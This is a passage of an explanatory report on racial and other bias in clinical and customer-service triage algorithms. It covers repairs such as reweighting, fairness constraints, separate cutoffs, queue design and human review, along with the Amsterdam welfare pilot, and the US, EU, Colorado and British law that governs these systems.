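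Leaving race out does little harm in decisions like whether to take a drug that anyone can have. It can do more harm when places are scarce, because the cutoff can exclude people who would benefit a great deal. Coots and colleagues considered a hypothetical case in which only the quarter of patients with the highest heart risk could get statins. Including race then gave Black patients an extra benefit equal to correctly treating about 80 more people per 10,000. Without rationing, no group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the three diseases. These figures may be too high because the researchers assumed that the models with race were accurate.

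But scarcity also makes race harder to defend as an input. Paulus and Kent argue that using race to help patients choose their own treatment is ethically very different from using it to rank them on a waiting list for donated organs. Triage is closer to the organ list. Including race could do the most good in triage, but it would move some patients up only by moving others down.

Much of the practical disagreement about including race therefore depends on the label. If the label is a good measure of need, a hospital that leaves race out should check whether it is missing sick people. If the label is spending or past treatment, adding race may only make the model better at copying unequal care. Leaving race out doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because other inputs can reveal it. Hiding patients' identity from language models made only some of them more consistent.

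### Reweighting and fairness constraints

Most technical research on repairs focuses on training. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* counted 267 papers that tried to reduce bias. About two-thirds changed the training method, 36% changed the data before training, and 12% adjusted the model's outputs afterwards. Some papers did more than one of these.

Reweighting makes some past cases count more than others during training. It is meant for data in which the label is linked to group membership for reasons that the model shouldn't learn. A common formula for the weight is

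share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label / share of cases with both

Suppose the broadband company has 1,000 past calls from each group, and agents escalated 300 from group A and 200 from group B. Escalated calls get a weight of 0.83 in group A and 1.25 (0.5 × 0.25 / 0.10) in group B, so each group has the equivalent of 250 escalated calls in the weighted data. Calls that agents didn't escalate get a weight of 1.07 in group A and 0.94 in group B.

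Giving more weight to the urgent calls that agents noticed from group B is a reasonable correction if they overlooked others, but it can't identify the calls they missed. If group B really had fewer urgent faults, the weights would introduce an error.

Reweighting is popular partly because it's easy. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* calls it a reasonable first choice for unbalanced data, since developers can keep their existing training method. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* describes a study of US Medicaid patients in which reweighting reduced bias between Black and White women in postpartum depression scores more than removing race did. The loss of accuracy can be small. When Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy reweighted their spending model, its balanced accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

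A fairness constraint is a limit built into the training. For example, the developer might look for the most accurate model whose rates of missed urgent calls differ by no more than 2 percentage points between the groups. This gives the developer more control than reweighting but takes more skill, and it works only if the organisation can retrain the model.

A constraint can also narrow a gap without helping the worse-served group. If a model misses 20% of urgent calls from group A and 40% from group B, it could meet the limit by missing 40% from both, so the company should check each group's rate as well as the difference. Inaccurate labels also make a constraint less effective, because the miss rates are calculated from them.

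### Amsterdam's fairer model

Amsterdam tested a reweighted model on real welfare applicants. The city wanted the software, called Smart Check, to pick out applications for investigation. Investigators can ask for bank statements and visit applicants' homes, so being wrongly selected is serious. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and past benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. The developers also tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

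The city wanted the share of applicants wrongly flagged to be the same in each group. The first version missed this goal on past applications, so the developers reweighted the training data by nationality. Among applicants whose cases deserved investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. They did the reverse among applicants whose cases did not.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) report what happened next:

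| Model and applications | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, past applications | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often | Wrongly flagged men 14% more often |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Roughly equal | The city made no correction for sex |
| Reweighted model, live pilot in 2023 | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women 22% more often |

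The model also flagged more people than the city intended, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

The nationality figure for the original model matches the underlying data, but it depends on the city's choice of measure. Lighthouse Reports shows that the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants, which is the 30% difference. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, it flagged 43.9% of the non-Dutch and 25.9% of the Dutch, a difference of 70%. But 39.6% of flags on Dutch applicants were mistaken, compared with 33.3% of flags on non-Dutch applicants.

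The pilot figures are less certain. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, and neither account gives a margin of error. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would then run from just below zero to about 7 percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance. Chance would be a less likely explanation if the model wrongly flagged a much larger share of applicants.

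The pilot also doesn't prove that reweighting created the new disparities. The reversal comes from comparing one set of applicants with a later set, and the developers never tried to correct for sex. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cutoff was probably too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of people flagged but might not have removed the gaps.

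Before the pilot, tests on past applications showed that reweighting had one side effect, a wider gap in wrongful flags between full-time parents and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, who advised the city informally, had warned that a correction for migrants as a whole might still leave the model unfair to migrant women. A city that tries this again should check the groups it didn't correct for, and run the model on new applications for some months before anyone acts on its output.

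### Separate cutoffs

An organisation that buys a model often can't retrain it, but it can usually change the cutoff. If the same score means different things in different groups, the organisation can address this by setting a different cutoff for each group.

Suppose the broadband company's score understates how urgent group B's faults are. Each group has 1,000 callers, and 200 of them have urgent faults:

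| Score | Group A callers | Urgent | Group B callers | Urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 or more | 200 | 140 | 100 | 85 |
| 80 to 84 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 75 to 79 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 25 |
| Below 75 | 700 | 30 | 800 | 60 |

With a cutoff of 80 for everyone, the priority queue takes 400 callers but misses 20% of group A's urgent faults and 42.5% of group B's. If the company raises the cutoff to 85 for group A and lowers it to 75 for group B, the queue still takes 400 callers but misses 30% of urgent faults in each group. It also reaches 280 callers with urgent faults instead of 275, because the 50 callers who lose their places include 20 with urgent faults and the 50 who replace them include 25.

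The change helps only because the company's score was wrong. If a score of 75 to 79 had meant a 20% chance of an urgent fault in both groups, only 10 of the 50 callers who gained places would have had urgent faults, and the company would have reached 10 fewer urgent callers than before.

Diabetes screening is an example of that second situation. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used a model whose risk estimates were accurate for each group. Among patients with diabetes, the model missed 1.7% of White patients and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients at the usual 1.5% cutoff. Cutoffs of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would make both miss rates 0.7%. But equalising either miss rates or screening rates would give some patients in both groups the wrong advice.

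*Mitigating Sociodemographic Bias in Opioid Use Disorder Prediction* reports a more typical result. Adjusting the cutoffs narrowed the gaps and caught more at-risk people in every group, but it lowered overall accuracy and the share of people without the disorder whom the model correctly cleared. The researchers could have reduced the gaps further, but they required the model to catch at least 70% of at-risk people and to be at least 50% accurate, an accuracy many clinics would find too low.

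To apply separate cutoffs, the organisation must know each person's group when it makes the decision, and discrimination law may prohibit it from using that information.

### Safer queues

Changing how a queue works can reduce bias without changing the model. In simulated clinic schedules, a method that counted the waiting time of the worst-off racial group removed the racial gap in waiting times with little loss of efficiency. The customer service measures below are recommendations rather than proven repairs, because they are based on how queues and voice systems work, not on trials.

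**A cap on waiting time** moves callers to the front once they have waited too long. In the earlier example of a single busy agent, high-ranked callers waited 8 minutes on average and low-ranked callers 82. Suppose a cap brings the low-ranked average down to 60 minutes. The agent can't work any faster, so the high-ranked average rises to 30. The gap between groups A and B falls from about 15 minutes to 6.

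Capping waits at 30 minutes would require more staff, because the average caller on that line waits 45 minutes. A cap also wouldn't help people who hang up before they reach it.

**Keeping value scores out of essential services** entirely removes the gap in the example, because the company stops ranking callers by how much they spend, but its highest-spending customers lose their short waits. The company could reasonably accept that on a line for stolen bank cards or lost connections and still rank callers by value on its sales line. If some callers need to go first, it can rank them by a measure of urgency, such as a line test. It should also check that other inputs, such as the type of contract, don't reproduce the value score.

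**Transferring callers to a person when the system's confidence is low** helps people whom a voice system misunderstands. In the earlier example, the system sent 68 of 1,000 callers from group A and 124 of 1,000 from group B to the wrong queue. Garbled speech caused 30 of group A's errors and 90 of group B's. If the system flagged half of those requests and passed them to a person, the errors would fall to 53 for group A and 79 for group B. If it flagged only a tenth, they would fall to 65 and 115.

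The benefit therefore depends on whether the system can detect its own failures, which Amazon's shopping chatbot often couldn't do with African American English. A company should test how often its system makes high-confidence errors for each group before it relies on such a rule. It should also let transferred callers keep their place in the queue, or the people the system misunderstands will still wait longest.

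**An easy route to a human** helps with some failures that the system doesn't detect, because customers can decide for themselves when to stop using it. The route shouldn't depend on the technology that has just failed. If the system can't recognise a caller's speech, it may not recognise the word "agent" either, so the menu should also accept a key press. The main cost is staff time, which companies often buy these systems to save.

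Companies could test these measures fairly cheaply. For a month, the broadband company could let a randomly chosen half of its callers use key presses from the start of the call, then compare how many people in each group got their fault fixed and how much time agents spent on each group.

### Human review

Human review can help when the reviewer has information that the model doesn't have. A nurse can see that a patient is struggling to breathe, and an agent can learn that a customer's medical alarm has stopped working. Review does less for errors that show up only across many cases, and the doctors in the 2019 study corrected little, if any, of the algorithm's bias.

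Reviewers also have biases. Amsterdam tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals. The city went back to relying on caseworkers after it stopped the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found that decision difficult because the manual process was biased too, the Pulitzer Center reports.

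Review is likely to be more useful if it concentrates on people just below the cutoff. In the example of separate cutoffs, 100 callers score from 75 to 79, and 35 of them have urgent faults. If an agent spent two minutes on each call and identified all 35, the share of urgent faults missed would fall from 20% to 15% in group A and from 42.5% to 30% in group B. This would take 3 hours and 20 minutes of staff time and 35 more places in the priority queue. Real agents would miss some of these faults, but they could review the calls without knowing anyone's race.

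## What does the law require of organisations that use these systems?

As of December 2026, US hospitals must look for clinical tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, but they don't have to look for every tool that disadvantages a racial group in some other way. Over the past year, US agencies have repealed rules that let them act against unintended racial disadvantage in programmes they fund. European and British law still prohibit such disadvantage unless the organisation can justify it. The EU's specific duties for AI triage systems won't apply until December 2027. Laws specific to AI mostly don't cover a company that answers its most valuable customers first. General US law rarely applies to such a company unless it discriminates on purpose, but in Britain it might have to justify the practice in court.

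### The US rule on clinical tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health law, prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly all hospitals. Section 92.210 of its regulations, printed in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), applies this to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers anything that supports clinical decisions, from a machine-learning model to a paper flowchart. A hospital has three duties:

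- Since 5 July 2024, it must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of such a tool.
- Since 1 May 2025, it must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of those characteristics.
- Since the same date, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulations that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. The other provisions remain in force (Federal Register, 2026).

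What counts as reasonable depends partly on the hospital's size and resources. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), suggests asking sellers which inputs their tools use, letting staff override a tool, and auditing its performance in real use. None of these steps is compulsory. The letter also suggests replacing the old kidney equation, which used race, with the race-free version.

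When HHS issued the rule, it rejected a proposal to protect hospitals that use a tool as its developer intended. It explained in the Federal Register that each hospital is responsible for its own use of a tool, regardless of the developer's liability. HHS also declined to require hospitals to tell patients which tools they use.

A separate federal rule requires developers of certified health-record software to give users, such as hospitals, information about their predictive tools, including whether the inputs measure race or sex. McDermott's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools* gives 31 December 2024 as the compliance date. HHS proposed dropping these disclosures in December 2025, so a hospital would be wise to require them in its contracts.

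During the Covid-19 pandemic, HHS investigated state triage plans for rationing hospital care, and six states revised theirs to prevent discrimination. It is unclear how actively HHS will enforce the duties that began in 2025. Shortly before they took effect, the American College of Radiology reported that the department had removed several online compliance resources and was reorganising.

### A hospital with a cost-based score

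The duty to identify tools doesn't seem to cover a score like the one in the 2019 study, the best-known case of racial bias in a health algorithm. Doctors use such a score to help choose patients for extra care, so it probably counts as a decision support tool. But the duty covers tools that measure race directly, and this score predicted spending and left out race. HHS explained that Section 1557 also prohibits discrimination by proxy, but that there are too many possible proxies for hospitals to have to find every tool that uses one.

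The hospital shouldn't rely on this. The algorithm in the 2019 study used age and sex, so the hospital would have to identify it anyway. The duty to reduce risk would then apply to discrimination from the tool's use. That duty isn't limited to the characteristics among the inputs, so read literally, it includes race. HHS might read it more narrowly, since it expects little action over the use of age when there is a good clinical reason for it.

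The hospital would also struggle to claim that it had no warning. HHS expects a hospital to consult public sources or ask the developer if it should know that a tool could discriminate. HHS's list of harmful algorithms raised in public comments on the rule included those that use past spending to predict need and so under-represent Black patients.

It is harder to say whether using the score would be illegal discrimination, because nobody designed it to disadvantage Black patients, and the Supreme Court hasn't settled whether Section 1557 covers unintended effects. In *CVS v. Doe*, people with HIV objected to an insurance plan that made them get their medicines by post. The Court dismissed the case without answering the question, according to CHLPI (2025), a health law centre at Harvard.

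For race, the government's position now points towards requiring intent. Section 1557 borrows its ban on race discrimination from Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and in July 2026 HHS stopped treating unintended effects as a violation of Title VI. Continuing to use the score after learning about the gap would count against the hospital, but US courts generally require proof that an organisation acted because of the harm to a group, not just that it knew about the harm and went ahead.

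The law offers even weaker protection against the overbooking software that made Black patients wait longer. Section 92.210 covers clinical decisions, and in 2024 HHS asked the public whether to extend it to tools for tasks such as patient scheduling. Section 1557's general ban on discrimination still applies to everything a hospital does, including scheduling appointments.

### How federal agencies dropped disparate impact

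Title VI prohibits race discrimination in any programme that receives federal money. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court treated the statute itself as covering only intentional discrimination. Agencies' regulations went further and prohibited methods with discriminatory effects, but the Court ruled that individuals can't sue under those regulations, which left only the agencies to enforce them.

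On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to end disparate-impact liability wherever possible. According to the law firm Thompson Coburn, the order told agencies to give such cases low priority and to review those already under way. An executive order can't repeal a statute or regulation, so the agencies had to amend their own rules.

The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules on 10 December 2025. *Justice Department Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (Hontos, Sullivan and Gillespie, 2025) describes this as the end of a 50-year-old system. The Department of Transportation (2026) did the same on 11 June 2026. *Title VI Shift* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Labor Department's change took effect on 2 July. The Department of Education (2026) published its own change on 24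 July.

HHS announced its rule on 23 July, with immediate effect. The department will still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence that discrimination was intentional. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, points out that the change applies only to Title VI and that other laws, such as the Fair Housing Act, still recognise disparate impact. HHS did not change the wording of section 92.210.

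### The dispute over disparate impact

Supporters of disparate-impact rules argue that neutral decisions about how a programme works can do serious harm. The Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation, says lawmakers knew this when they designed federal health programmes, and that an effects test was meant to ensure people of all races benefited. NHeLP, a US health law organisation, argues that such rules let communities challenge delays in treatment without having to prove intent.

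That argument is especially strong for algorithms. The developers of the algorithm in the 2019 study deliberately left race out of it, so an investigator looking for racist intent would probably find none, even though sicker Black patients were losing places to healthier White ones.

A notice in the Federal Register (2026) argues against disparate-impact liability on the grounds that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, doesn't expressly let agencies go further, and has never been amended by Congress to do so. The Department of Justice adds that disparate-impact liability raises constitutional concerns and costs organisations money. HHS also believes that this liability encouraged organisations to balance their numbers by race to avoid trouble.

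The textual argument is serious for Title VI, but it doesn't settle whether an effects test is good policy, since Congress could still add one to the statute. The worry about racial balancing also has some merit, because a clinic that equalised its diabetes screening rates would give some patients the wrong advice.

But disparate-impact law normally lets an organisation defend a gap by giving a good reason for it. A clinic that screens for diabetes according to risk has such a reason. The hospital with the cost score would find its choice much harder to defend, since predicting illness finds more sick patients and requires no racial quota. Using disparities only as evidence of intent is a poor substitute for disparate-impact law when the harm comes from a badly chosen label.

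### Colorado's narrower law

States can protect people more than federal law does. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required organisations to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, whether or not it was intended, but the act never took effect. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the state's attorney general confirmed after a federal lawsuit challenged the act that he wouldn't enforce it in the summer of 2026, while its replacement was waiting to take effect.

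Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces the Colorado AI Act, on 14 May 2026. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless a challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The remaining requirements are mostly transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

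These duties apply when software materially influences an important decision in an area such as health care, lending, insurance or essential government services. A Colorado hospital that uses a score to decide who gets extra care should therefore prepare for them. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) doesn't include ordinary customer service in its list of the areas covered.

### The EU's postponed duties

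The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Those listed in Annex III include emergency patient triage systems, software that ranks emergency calls, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as healthcare. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign trained staff to supervise it, and public bodies must also assess its effect on people's rights before using it.

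These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. National Law Review gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted technical standards and guidance to be ready first.

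The cost-based care score isn't an emergency triage system, but it would probably still be high-risk if a public health authority used it to decide who qualifies for a service. A private hospital's use of the same score might fall outside the list.

The delay doesn't suspend older laws. The EU's 2000 Race Equality Directive prohibits indirect race discrimination in healthcare and in services offered to the public, and a 2004 directive prohibits indirect sex discrimination in goods and services. If a patient shows facts that suggest discrimination, the hospital has to prove that it didn't discriminate. EU law has no equally general ban on age, disability or religious discrimination in services, though many member states have their own bans.

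The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they significantly affect someone. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The hospital in the 2019 study asked doctors only about patients whose scores were above the 55th percentile. A European hospital that did the same would have to consider whether the restriction covers the patients below that line, since the score alone ruled out extra care for them.

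### Indirect discrimination in Britain

The Equality Act 2010 applies to public and private services, with no exception for software. Under section 19, a patient challenging the cost score would have to show that it disadvantaged them and others of their race. The hospital would then have to show that using the score was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

The patient wouldn't have to explain how the algorithm produced the gap. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), Black and minority ethnic civil servants had a lower pass rate in a promotion test, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court ruled that the civil servants didn't need to prove the reason. The ruling helps people who can see a system's results but not how it works.

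Directing scarce help to the patients who need it most is clearly a legitimate aim. The hospital would have difficulty showing that its method was proportionate, because training the model to predict something else could serve that aim better. In British law, saving money is not normally enough on its own to justify discrimination. In the 2019 study, even a model designed to find avoidable costs selected more Black patients than one that predicted total cost.

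Public bodies such as NHS hospitals must also consider equality before they act. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without doing enough to check whether it was biased by race or sex. The court didn't need proof that the software was biased. A public hospital that buys a triage tool without checking how it treats different groups risks breaching the same duty.

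### A company that answers high-value customers first

The telephone company that ranks callers by predicted spending runs an ordinary support queue, which isn't high-risk under the EU's AI Act. A heading in Annex III refers to "essential private services", but the only private services listed under it are credit scoring and life and health insurance. The company's main duty under the Act is to make sure customers know when they are talking to a machine. Section 92.210 doesn't apply, because the company isn't making clinical decisions.

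General US law covers some versions of this queue, but usually not the simple one that ranks everybody by spending:

| US law | When it could apply |
|---|---|
| Title VI | The company receives federal funding for the service and discriminates intentionally by race |
| Section 1981, a civil-rights law from 1866 | The company intentionally treats customers differently by race when making or carrying out contracts |
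| Americans with Disabilities Act | A disabled customer can't use the voice menu |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The company misleads customers or causes them substantial harm they can't reasonably avoid |
| New Jersey's civil-rights rules of December 2025 | The ranking has an unjustified effect on a protected group |

Section 1981 would matter if the company filled gaps in its information about a customer with the average value of that customer's racial group, as the bank in Ukanwa and Rust's model does. That is intentional different treatment, even if the company only wants to make more money. A score based on each customer's own spending is much harder to challenge.

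The Federal Trade Commission Act could apply if a company makes false statements about how it handles calls, such as a recording that promises to answer calls in the order they arrive while the software moves big spenders forward. A long wait on a line for reporting stolen bank cards might also count as an unfair practice if customers lose money and have no other way to report the theft. It is disputed whether a racial gap can be unfair in this sense without such a loss.

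Lenders are also subject to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in every part of a credit transaction. The Act could cover a bank's practice of making some loan applicants wait longer, although lawyers disagree about whether it covers unintended effects.

British law is easier to apply to the company. The Equality Act covers the quality of a service as well as refusal to provide it, so a longer wait can be a disadvantage. In the earlier example of a very busy line, group B waited an average of 52 minutes and group A 38. Keeping profitable customers could be a legitimate aim, but a court would ask whether the company could achieve it with less harm, for instance by ranking callers only on its sales line. A gap of a minute or two would be much easier to defend. The Race Equality Directive requires a similar justification in EU countries.

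Disabled customers in Britain also have a right to reasonable adjustments, which service providers must make in advance. A company whose voice system can't understand people with a speech impairment should offer them another way to reach an agent without waiting for a complaint.

### Measuring race and acting on it

An organisation that records race to audit its system may break the law if it then uses race to decide who gets help, because the law also prohibits treating individuals differently by race. The repairs described earlier therefore carry very different legal risks.

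Auditing is the legally safest reason to collect data on race. British data protection law permits organisations to use sensitive data to monitor equality, provided they don't use it to make decisions about particular people. In the EU, the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendments extended the legal basis for some processing to detect bias.

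US law doesn't generally prohibit such audits, but the government has sent conflicting signals. The law firm Pillsbury notes that in July 2025 the attorney general advised organisations with federal funding to check the racial impact of neutral criteria, and that five months later the Justice Department abolished liability for that impact. An audit can also produce evidence for someone who sues, so organisations have reason to involve lawyers early, but they still need to measure a gap in order to fix it.

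Changing the label is safer than changing people's scores by race. The hospital can use racial data to discover that cost is a poor measure of illness, then train a new model that applies the same rule to everyone. The Supreme Court's employment decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives some support to this approach. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion test because too few Black candidates had qualified, and the Court ruled that this was race discrimination. But it also said that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to all races before anyone takes it. By analogy, a hospital would do better to correct its model before using it than to discard a ranking because of the racial result.

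Separate cutoffs are much riskier, because two patients with the same score would get different decisions based on their race. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions under both the Constitution and Title VI. The Court still allowed some race-conscious remedies for specific past discrimination that broke the law, which may help defend the US transplant network's decision to give waiting time back to Black kidney patients. A general wish to narrow a gap is unlikely to justify using race. The race-aware appointment schedule that removed the gap in waiting times carries the same legal risk.

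US policy on such repairs has since become stricter. LeadingAge reports that the July 2026 HHS rule deleted a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they weren't serving adequately. In September, HHS (2026) announced that it had found violations of Title VI and Section 1557 in admissions at Duke University's medical school. That case concerned students, but the same laws would apply to a hospital's triage cutoffs.

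British law also treats separate racial cutoffs as direct discrimination, which an organisation can't defend as proportionate. The Equality Act does allow "positive action", meaning proportionate steps to help a group overcome a disadvantage. Advertising a care programme in neighbourhoods where few people have joined would probably qualify. Moving one patient ahead of an equally sick patient because of race would be much harder to defend.
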